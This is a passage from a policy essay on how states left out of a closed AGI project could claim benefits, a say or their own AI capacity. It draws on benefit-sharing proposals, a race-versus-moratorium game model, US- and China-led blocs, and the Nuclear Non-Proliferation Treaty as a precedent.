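The model includes only two countries and leaves out war and sabotage. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a pact that suits both players could be bad for everyone else, who might prefer a complete ban or might lose from slower progress. For excluded states, though, timing is a bigger problem. The leader shares discoveries on the way to the breakthrough but keeps the breakthrough itself, and the laggard then bears the penalty forever. Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AGI promise the largest payments after AGI exists. By then, in the model, the laggard can no longer threaten to race again, which was its only leverage.

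### The price of abstention

If the project is certain to keep its promises, it must promise a state at least as much as that state would expect to gain by trying to build AGI itself. To use invented figures, suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, and a state near the frontier has a 10% chance of doing so at a cost of 4. Trying is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to that state, so the project must promise it benefits worth at least 6 for abstaining.

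The project might offer more than that. If the state's 10% chance comes at the project's expense, the project loses 10 by competing, plus any extra danger a second developer brings. Any transfer between 6 and 10 then leaves both better off than racing would.

A state with no compute has no chance of building AGI, so it gives up nothing by abstaining and can't demand anything in return. A state with a 2% chance is in the same position, because it would have to spend 4 for an expected return of 2.

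| State | Chance of winning | Cost of trying | Minimum payment for abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the frontier | 10% | 4 | 6 |
| The same state after building more data centres | 15% | 4 | 11 |
| Far behind | 2% | 4 | 0 |
| No compute | 0% | Cannot try | 0 |

Payment for abstention therefore rewards capable states and misses the poorest. France might get something, but Chad would not.

The proposal may also reward states for threatening to build AGI. Suppose the state near the frontier spends 3 on data centres, which raises its chance of winning to 15%. The payment it would need to abstain rises by 5, so it makes a profit of 2 even if it never meant to build AGI. If several states did this, the project would pay more, and the world would have more of the hardware that the bargain was supposed to limit. The project could remove the incentive by basing payments on each state's capability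 at some past date, but it would then be paying states for having been ahead on that date.

The calculation so far assumes that a state loses nothing when someone else wins. If it would lose 20, competing also gives it a 10% chance of avoiding that loss, so the benefits it would require to abstain rise to 8. A rival that expected to lose its security might put the loss at 900 and require 96, nearly everything that AGI is worth in the example. This is one reason to doubt that any project could offer China enough to abstain.

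A poor country may have other things to offer, such as letting inspectors in, refusing to host another country's secret data centre, or supplying minerals. But many countries can offer the same things, which limits what any one of them can get in return. A better argument for Chad is that a permanent ban also takes away its chance to develop AGI later. If training becomes much cheaper, a country that has no chance today might have one in fifteen years, and a payment based on present capability leaves out that possibility.

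### Other grounds for a share

Forethought's draft treaty would avoid the worst of this problem, because it would divide the non-members' shares by country and population, regardless of which states could have built AGI. Chad would get a share as long as it stayed in good standing. But a project needs some other reason to pay states that have nothing to give up.

The simplest ground for sharing is need. Dennis and colleagues note that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and money does more good for them than for anyone in France. But this ground applies to every rich institution, so a hungry family in Chad has the same claim on oil companies and foreign governments as on an AGI project. Supporters of sharing can make the claim more specific where AI causes the need, for instance by replacing the cheap labour that a country used to export.

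The risk that outsiders bear is another ground for sharing benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, expected developing countries to suffer some of the greatest damage from dangerous AI. If the project puts everyone's life at risk, each person has the same thing at stake, which suggests an equal payment per person. On that basis India would receive about 18% of the total, whatever its chances of building AGI. The project would also have to pay in advance, since it could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe. The risk also supports outsiders' claim to a say in the project, which payment would not satisfy.

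Some advocates might appeal to the principle of the common heritage of mankind in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the convention, no state may claim the minerals of the deep seabed, and an international authority must share the proceeds of mining them, with particular regard for developing countries.

The comparison with AGI is weak in one respect, because nobody made the seabed, whereas engineers and investors would make AGI. However, they would make it partly from text that people all over the world wrote. Dennis and colleagues describe proposals for public data trusts, which would license data to developers and collect a percentage of the revenue. This argument would justify some payment, but not much to countries whose people have published little online.

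The common heritage principle is a better fit for resources that nobody made but that AGI might make valuable, such as minerals in space. Even on the seabed, the principle has had limited success. A 1994 agreement removed the duty to transfer mining technology to developing countries, and the United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

### Membership of MAGIC

A government could also receive its share by joining the project or by buying into it. The MAGIC consortium, which Hausenloy and his co-authors proposed in 2023, is an early example of sharing through membership. One international body would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban training runs above a limit. The paper suggested 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the figure the MIRI researchers later chose. Members would also stop exporting AI chips to states that refused to sign.

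Every signatory would get an equitable share of the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the first benefits to be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which the consortium could pass on at almost no cost. Larger profits would follow if the consortium built safe general-purpose AI.

A state would qualify by signing, so Chad would have as good a claim to the benefits as France. The proposal also gives the consortium a practical reason to want Chad to sign, since a ban works better when more countries join. But participation in the research would be narrow, for security reasons. Hausenloy and his co-authors said that abstaining states would gain real influence over AI, yet they proposed no voting rules and no formula for dividing the benefits. They also set aside the question of whether governments would agree to such a ban.

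One of their precedents for fair sharing was TRIPS, the patent agreement that developing countries had to fight to loosen.

### Buying shares in AGI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would let foreigners share the benefits by buying stock. In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", sells stock to people, funds and governments everywhere, including America's rivals, with a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. In another version, several companies compete. The US government could still block an unsafe product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalize the company or force foreigners to sell.

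Bostrom hopes that governments and wealthy people who own part of the leading company will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, though they would not have to abstain to buy ordinary shares. He concedes that share ownership is not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own AGI efforts, but he thinks it might slow them a little, and might do more if everyone came to see the race as extremely dangerous.

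Bostrom admits that each person in a poorer country would have very little influence, but he compares his model with what he sees as the realistic alternative, a national project in the United States that would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for current share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a national project in which every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. By this measure, his model is slightly less unequal than the national project.

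Those figures describe ownership, and votes could be much more concentrated. Bostrom suggests several classes of share. Anyone could buy class A shares, with one vote each. Class C shares, with 1,000 votes each, might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. He offers these vote counts only as an illustration, but if 1% of the shares were class C and the rest class A, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. He adds that the United States could offer class C shares to countries that help it keep chips from its rivals, so a government might have to side with the United States to get much voting power.

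Shares also cost money. Forethought's treaty would give every state in good standing at least 0.026% of the project free. If AGI Corp were worth $5 trillion (another invented figure), Chad would have to pay $1.3 billion for the same stake. Charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them, as Bostrom suggests, and governments could tax the profits and spend some of the money abroad, but both depend on generosity. Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which have large state investment funds, would do much better. Open Global Investment is therefore a good offer for rich middle powers but a poor one for countries with neither compute nor capital, which payment for abstention would also miss.

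### Can money replace a say?

Many governments could reasonably accept a large annual payment in place of a vote. One vote among 193 seldom changes a decision, whereas the payment could fund hospitals and power stations. A government could also use part of the money to hire engineers and lawyers, who might win it more influence over AI than a vote would.

If AGI made the world rich enough, even a tiny share might cover everything people need. Bostrom imagines an owner of 1,000 galaxies who gives away 0.1% of them, enough for every living person to have ten solar systems. He doesn't rely on such a donation happening, but the example shows why someone who expects enormous growth might care little about the exact division.

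One objection to the proposal is that growth can't satisfy some wants. Bostrom points out that some preferences are positional, meaning they concern how much one has compared with others. A country that wants to be safe from a stronger neighbour is no safer when both become a hundred times richer. Shared benefits also can't compensate people who die because the project lost control of its AI.

A state without a say also can't protect its payment. If a treaty gave outsiders 10% of the profits, the members could then decide to supply AI to their own companies at cost. The members' economies would boom, but the project would make no profit and outsiders would receive nothing. A fixed sum, or a percentage of the value of everything the project supplies, would be harder to avoid paying, though outsiders would still need the right to inspect the accounts.

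A president who accepts money in return for his country's vote may also be giving up a vote that belongs to citizens who never elected him and to later generations who will get none of the money. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting each state end the arrangement and reclaim its vote after a set period, such as ten years.

Dennis and colleagues include decision-making power among the benefits to share, and call this "sharing governance". They cite a United Nations count of membership in seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. The members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none.

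The two answers conflict less when applied to particular decisions. Money can replace a say in the project's commercial decisions, where an outsider's main interest is financial, but not in decisions about the risks and limits the project imposes on everyone else.

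## What excluded states can do instead

Excluded states can act before a project makes them an offer. They can press for limits that bind every country, join a bloc led by the United States or China, or build their own AI. Some governments are already combining these options. Kazakhstan, a member of both blocs, also signed an appeal for limits in September 2026. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the same appeal, then signed an American-led security declaration two months later.

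### Limits on everyone

If nobody built superintelligence, no state would gain overwhelming power from it or be under a ban that others escaped. Common limits could therefore address the complaints about both power and the ban.

The most prominent attempt is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched on 21 September. Besides safety testing and a possible UN body, the 22 leaders who first signed it asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to give countries in every region access to trusted evaluators. Access to evaluators matters to a state like Kenya, which might otherwise have to take a developer's word that a model is safe.

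The Call is more modest than its title suggests. It asks UN members only to "explore" a new institution, and it would not pause or cap training. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding and leaves the capability thresholds to later negotiations. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea were missing from the launch list, and no Latin American leader signed.

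Two days later, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He told other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people. But a Kenyan law that governs what a company sells in Kenya can't stop that company from training a dangerous model in Virginia.

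The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not object to international oversight of AI within the UN. China gives up little by taking this position as long as the United States refuses such oversight.

Common limits would give excluded states a say only if they had a vote in the body that set the limits, which they would not have in a council of two like the one in the MIRI draft. The limits would also protect their independence, because no project could grow powerful enough to dominate everyone. In return, excluded states would give up their claim to build AGI, and there would be no AGI profits to share. Countries that hope AI will cure diseases or speed up growth would have to wait longer.

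### The US-China dialogue

No worldwide limit can work unless the United States and China accept it, and they are talking mainly to each other. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, calls this a duopoly and warns that a dialogue about strategic stability could become an effort to set rules for everyone. It compares the planned channel for AI incidents with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both sides then knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but nobody has agreed what counts as an AI incident. The Tribune argues that India should help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers do so alone.

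The US and China have settled very little so far. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The spoken understanding about military AI also covered autonomy. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The reported outcomes include no limit on training and no role for other countries. A new US rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the meeting, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp,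 China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The complaint is therefore mostly about what the talks might become. Excluded states that want common limits also have reason to want the talks, since the two powers are unlikely to accept limits without first discussing them in private. Excluded states would have a stronger objection if the two powers then presented their terms as final.

### When would the two powers accept limits?

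*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a superpower's own interests. In its model, a frontrunner state and a laggard state each choose to race or pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a risk it would not run if it paused.

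A safe win is worth 1. If the other state wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. Loss of control costs both states *C*, so *C* = 2 means that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. A state will keep to a mutual pause if:

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e<sup>−*B*</sup>) × *q* − 1

Here *s*, the chance that a racing winner stays in control, is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The boost from racing, *B*, equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ measures how unpredictable the race is.

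For two equally capable states, *q* is 0.5. With *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause can hold once *C* exceeds about 1.6. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too unless *C* exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause.

| Two equally capable states | A mutual pause can hold above | Each pauses even if the other races above |
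|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| Smaller prize for winning (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| Less predictable race (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

In the model, a state with a lead is more willing to accept a mutual pause than the state behind it. At the settings in the first row, a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning would accept a pause however small *C* was, because it would probably win anyway. The laggard would accept only if *C* exceeded 3.6. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump gives an American lead of at least a year as his reason for not sharing technology with China, and rules out "putting on brakes". In the model, such a lead means the United States would give up less in a mutual pause, and China is the state that would need persuading.

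Excluded states are not players in this model, but it is easy to add one that cannot win and gets the loser's payoff. It gains 0.15 × (1 − *W* + *C*) if both superpowers pause instead of racing, and this gain is positive whenever *C* is above zero. Common limits therefore serve the interests of an excluded state such as Chad even when they don't serve America's. This assumes that the state loses nothing by waiting, which is hard to believe of a country where AI could improve hospitals and schools.

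Chad can't force a superpower to pause AGI development, but other excluded states could make a pause more attractive. Neutral states could provide inspectors to help each side trust the other. Suppliers could promise to withhold equipment from a state that broke the pause, which would reduce what it gained by racing. A new contender would probably make a pause less attractive, since Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

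The numbers are sensitive to the assumed risk of racing. If that risk were 5% instead of 15%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. A pause in the model is also temporary, and one of the two states still eventually reaches superintelligence. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

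In practice, each government's own estimate of *C* is what matters. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly recognize the danger, but much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, including an executive order by President Biden that Trump revoked in 2025. The Tribune reports that Trump now calls the wider alarm about AI a "hoax", and a president who believes that will estimate *C* at close to zero.

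### Joining a bloc

A government that expects no worldwide limits on AI can try to secure its supply from one of the leaders. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, Erez Askal, head of Israel's national AI directorate, says that technological sovereignty now comes from deep alliances, an idea he calls "Collaborative Sovereignty".

The US-led Pax Silica has about two dozen members. CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes it as a non-binding framework that gives members access to shared investment opportunities and pushes them towards joint projects and export controls. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign its new declaration within about a week of the first ten governments.

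The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November appears in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree on which technologies and infrastructure need protection from theft or hostile control. They also resolve to set up working groups, for which the State Department lists five topics, including AI adoption and supply chain security. The declaration contains no voting rule and no promise of chips or models. Members can therefore help shape how they protect the supply chain, but they get no vote on what American developers build or whom those developers serve. Japan and Australia, both members, still lost access to two American models in June 2026.

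States that join Pax Silica may have to stay out of rival initiatives. In August, Reuters described an undated State Department draft, addressed to 35 governments, warning that members could not belong to both. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft reads. It is unclear whether the department sent it in that form. Kazakhstan was then the only country known to belong to both Pax Silica and a rival bloc. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* reports that its government joined Pax Silica hoping for investment and technology transfer. Under the draft's rule, Kazakhstan could not remain in both.

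The founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xi Jinping presents the organization as an answer to exclusion, and has warned of a "new historical injustice" in AI. The founding agreement promises consultation and shared benefits, but the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no voting rule and no entitlement to computing power.

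The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July 2026, is open to every member state. Chad can speak there on the same terms as the United States, but the Dialogue can't order a developer or a government to do anything.

| Body | Who can take part | What participants can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | States that sign its declaration; the draft letter would shut out members of rival bodies | Joint projects and common security policies, without binding force |
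| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Cooperation programmes; the published summary gives no voting rule |
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | The United States and China | Whatever the two agree between themselves |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Nothing binding |

A bloc can offer a share of the benefits sooner than a worldwide treaty could. Its members get a limited say and give up some of their independence in exchange for that share. One such bloc, Pax Silica, also aims to reduce reliance on adversaries' AI models. A member that pursued this aim strictly would have to avoid Chinese open-weight models, which are among the best AI a state can keep without anyone's permission.

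### Building their own

A state that trusts neither bloc can train its own model, pool resources with others, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The White House has encouraged a version of this, with Kratsios recommending "sovereign infrastructure and domestic capacity" in his Security Council speech (Anews, *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence*, 2026).

Anton Leicht thinks pursuing sovereignty can backfire. In Schwab and colleagues' summary of his argument, countries with no frontier developer suffer AI's disruption but capture few of its gains, and reflexively seeking sovereignty leaves them on a "permanent periphery". He also thinks these countries' laws can do little to restrain frontier developers, so they should focus on governing how people use AI.

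The argument against most small national models is convincing. A government that trains a weak model has less money left for electricity, engineers and access to better AI, and the leaders in AI have little reason to care that the model exists.

The argument is weaker against a pooled effort. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is about 0.6% a year of the combined output of Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea. Each of the six spends a larger share of its output on defence. Time and hardware would be harder to find than money, since the group would start well behind and would probably need American chips. If a closed project imposed a training limit first, the group would be too late.

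A state may also want a second-best model as insurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that losing access to foreign AI would cost a country 100 in a year, and that a domestic substitute would save 40 of that and cost 2 a year to maintain. The substitute is worth having if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 5%. If foreign AI became so much better that the substitute saved only 10, the chance would have to exceed 20%. This kind of insurance therefore becomes less worthwhile as the leaders pull ahead, which partly supports Leicht.

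Open weights make a fallback model much cheaper, because someone else has paid for the training. CNA reports that Chinese open-weight models have gained quickly on the best American systems, but that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to some of its leading models. A government that wants a fallback should therefore download a model while it can and buy the chips to run it. Rented chips are less secure, because a supplier country could restrict anyone's access to them. According to Global Times, the US Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected.

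Schwab and colleagues also tested the sceptical view of middle-power regulation by examining what twenty jurisdictions had enacted. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU imposed a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. These findings support Leicht's doubts about the present rules. Schwab and colleagues reply that these governments can fill many of the gaps without waiting for a treaty and build the testing and reporting systems that any treaty would need.

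Domestic AI can satisfy a state's claim to build and some of its claim to independence. But it gives the state no say over a dangerous project elsewhere, and a new frontier developer would add to the danger.

### Who has leverage

Jacob Helberg, the American official who convenes Pax Silica, told Congress that the central question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and "who will be forced to depend on those who do" (New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*). Some excluded states control part of those foundations, which gives them bargaining power whichever course they choose.

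| Source of leverage | States that have it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment and parts | Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea | Chips already sold keep working; these states depend on American protection or trade |
| Minerals | China; to a lesser extent Kazakhstan and Congo | Buyers can eventually open new mines and refineries |
| Markets | EU, India, Brazil | A closed project may not need many customers |
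| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Norway, Canada | Many countries can offer sites |
| Little or none | Chad, Haiti, most small island states | |

States that supply chip-making equipment have the strongest bargaining position, because ASML is the only source of the most advanced machines. Withholding equipment works slowly, though, since it limits future chips but leaves existing data centres running. A coalition also has good reason to recruit these states early. Forethought's coalition would make them founders, and the states still outside would then have much less bargaining power.

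China has shown how a state can use minerals as leverage. It controls most of the world's supply of several of them, and CNA describes how it used that position to retaliate in the 2025 tariff war. It then suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until late November 2026, which gives Washington a reason to keep the trade truce. Kazakhstan has large reserves but can't yet cut off anyone's supply as China can.

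Experts disagree about how much leverage a large market gives. Schwab and colleagues describe the view that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and just write extra safety documents for Europe. The opposing view is that rules requiring changes to the model can spread worldwide, because keeping separate versions is expensive. The EU would therefore gain more influence by regulating how developers train and test their models than by requiring more documentation.

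A state with energy or land to offer is in its strongest bargaining position before a data centre is built. Developers in a hurry will pay for power that is available now, but they can go to another country if the terms are bad. After construction, the host could threaten to cut off the electricity, but it would need to be ready for the response of whichever government depended on the data centre.

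Chad has none of these advantages by itself. It does have a vote in the UN General Assembly, and through the African Union it belongs to a market of about 1.5 billion people on a continent with much of the world's cobalt. But Chad would benefit from that cobalt only if Congo were willing to accept less for itself to get Chad better terms.

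## The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent

In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union offered most of the world's governments a bargain much like the one a closed AGI project would offer. Nearly all of them eventually accepted, and the resulting treaty, the NPT, has been in force since 1970.

Supporters of a two-tier regime for AGI can point to how long the NPT has lasted, and opponents can point to the promises its leading members haven't kept. Diplomats and scholars still dispute whether such a bargain can be fair, and whether states comply with it because they think it's fair or for other reasons.

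### What the treaty requires

The UN's disarmament office publishes the text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Six of its provisions are the most important.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | May not transfer nuclear weapons or help other states to make them | May not make or accept nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them |
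| III | No duty to admit inspectors | Must accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | May use nuclear energy peacefully, and must help others to do so if they can | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |
| IX(3) | Exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Did not |
| X | May leave after three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests | The same |

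China qualifies as a nuclear-weapon state under the cut-off date in Article IX because it tested its first bomb in October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. Moving the date would take an amendment, and under Article VIII any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto one.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the treaty's inspections and also runs an aid programme for peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have volunteered for some inspections, but these cover only a tiny fraction of their facilities.

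Article VI requires the parties to negotiate an end to the arms race "at an early date" but sets no deadline for disarmament and assigns nobody to check progress. Article III, by contrast, gave the first non-nuclear members 180 days to start negotiating their inspection agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force.

Some of the promised benefits also proved worthless. Article V offered non-nuclear states cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals and mines. The idea was impractical, and no such service ever existed.

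### What the non-aligned states asked for

Diplomats negotiated the treaty in a UN disarmament committee in Geneva. Eight of the committee's members belonged to neither Cold War bloc: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In 1965 the General Assembly adopted their main demand, that the treaty contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The eight wanted the nuclear powers to take specific steps, such as ending nuclear tests and the production of material for bombs, while other states gave up the right to build nuclear weapons. Several also wanted a binding pledge that no nuclear power would attack a state without nuclear weapons.

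The drafts that Washington and Moscow presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble and set no end date for the treaty. Mexico then proposed the duty to negotiate on disarmament that became Article VI, and a stronger duty to share peaceful technology. Other non-nuclear states, including American allies such as Italy, won a 25-year term. The final text included no specific steps towards disarmament. The non-nuclear states received a Security Council resolution promising help to victims of a nuclear attack, rather than a binding pledge, and every nuclear-weapon state would have a veto in the Council.

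The two superpowers made these concessions because they needed signatures from countries that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany, Sweden and India. But the non-aligned states won mostly promises about the future, while they had to forgo nuclear weapons from the day they joined.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the treaty. The best-known statement of its reasons is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), in which Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He asked why India's nuclear weapons would be dangerous if those of the five recognized nuclear powers made those states more secure. He wrote that India could accept disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that divided states into haves and have-nots.

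Singh added that many states without nuclear weapons were still protected by them. NATO's non-nuclear members, Japan, South Korea and Australia all relied on American weapons. By his account, only Africa and southern Asia lay outside every such arrangement. India had fought a war with China in 1962 and believed that China was helping Pakistan to build a bomb, yet it had no nuclear ally. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid".

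One answer to his question is that a bomb can make its owner safer but the world more dangerous, because each new nuclear state adds a chance of accident, theft or war. This is a good reason for India not to build a bomb, but it does not explain why Britain should keep one. Supporters of a closed AGI project likewise argue that each additional developer adds risk.

Singh's principle also supports two opposite policies, since states would be equal if all of them disarmed or if all of them armed. India had long campaigned for universal disarmament, but its tests moved the world in the other direction. Pakistan tested its own devices less than three weeks later.

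The comparison with apartheid is loose. South Africa classified people by race and denied most of them a vote, whereas the NPT classifies states by the date of their first nuclear test, and each government chose whether to join. The test date put China in the upper tier and Germany and Japan in the lower one. The phrase still spread well beyond India. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who chaired the treaty's 1995 conference, warned against "the rules of nuclear apartheid".

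Unfairness may not have been India's main reason for building the bomb. Singh himself says the motive was security. An essay in Himal Southasian, a South Asian magazine, rejects that explanation too, because India's relations with China and other neighbours had improved over the previous decade. It also dismisses the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid as an excuse by the bomb's apologists.

### A promise without a deadline

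The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. The treaty's five nuclear powers cite these cuts as proof that they take Article VI seriously. But most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and the last of those agreements, New START, has expired. All five powers are modernizing their arsenals.

In a non-binding opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. When the Marshall Islands later sued Britain for failing to negotiate, the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case without ruling on whether Britain had broken its promise.

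The non-nuclear states had their best chance to enforce the bargain in 1995, when the treaty's 25-year term ran out. They could have renewed it for a fixed period and made the next renewal depend on disarmament, but they agreed to make it permanent. In exchange, they got a set of principles on disarmament, a promise to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Governments concluded a test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force. A conference on the Middle East, planned for 2012, did not take place.

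Because the treaty is now permanent, each non-nuclear state can count on its neighbours to forgo nuclear weapons without worrying about the next renewal. But the non-nuclear states can now put pressure on the five nuclear-weapon states only by withdrawing or refusing further cooperation. Forethought's draft treaty for AGI has an expiry date, as the NPT originally did, and the history of the NPT suggests that outsiders should not give up that date in exchange for promises.

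Some non-nuclear states tried another approach in 2017, when 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the treaty has not made any state disarm. It did give non-nuclear states a rule of their own that treats all members equally.

#### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet every five years or so to review the treaty. The eleventh conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three consecutive conferences had never failed before.

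The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, a non-nuclear party to the treaty. The United States and Israel had attacked its inspected nuclear sites. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that a later draft had dropped a condemnation of the attacks. Many other delegations wanted the document to criticize Iran for failing to cooperate with inspectors.

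The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about much else but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the deletions included criticism of new and larger arsenals and the principle that making the treaty permanent does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons permanently. Many non-nuclear states understood the deal they made in 1995 to include that principle.

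A failed conference does not release any state from its legal obligations under the treaty. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume other states would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear-weapon states did not keep theirs.

### India's exception

India faced restrictions on nuclear trade for more than thirty years because it stayed outside the treaty. After its 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control nuclear trade. From 1992, members generally refused to trade with any country the treaty defined as a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspection, which India would not do.

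In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception that let India buy reactors and fuel if it separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and let inspectors into the civilian ones. India kept its weapons and could build more. It therefore got much of what Article IV offers without having to forgo nuclear weapons, as other states had agreed to do in return.

In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Tannenwald sees some justification for India's view that the waiver corrected an injustice. But she argues that the waiver undermined the principle that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad, by implying that what mattered was who had them. Pakistan asked for the same exception, did not get it, and then blocked talks on a treaty to end production of material for bombs.

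The Nuclear Suppliers Group granted India a waiver in 2008 that allowed civilian nuclear trade, even though India had built nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Pakistan had also done so but failed to get a similar waiver, so defiance alone wasn't enough. India was a large market for reactors and a useful partner for the United States in Asia. A state that breaks the rules of an AGI regime might likewise win acceptance later, but only if the leading powers wanted something else from it.

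### Why most states have kept the bargain

Tannenwald thinks a two-tier rule can be fair if the inequality has a principled basis. For the NPT, that basis was that the inequality was temporary and would end in disarmament. Most non-nuclear states now believe that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep their weapons indefinitely, so the treaty is losing the justification for its inequality.

Non-nuclear states also object to how the treaty operates. The Security Council enforces the ban on new nuclear states, but no institution monitors disarmament. Article IV doesn't forbid enriching uranium, yet the United States has pressed some countries to give it up because the same plants can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. It objected when South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, but it lets Japan do both. South Korean leaders found this deeply unfair, and the case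 suggests that being an ally does not keep a state out of the lower tier.

Sceptics doubt that fairness affects what governments do. Christopher Ford, a former American official, observes in an essay for the Hudson Institute that people seldom use moral terms to describe inequality in other military technologies. Critics like him think that states decide whether to build nuclear weapons based on security and use complaints about fairness as an excuse.

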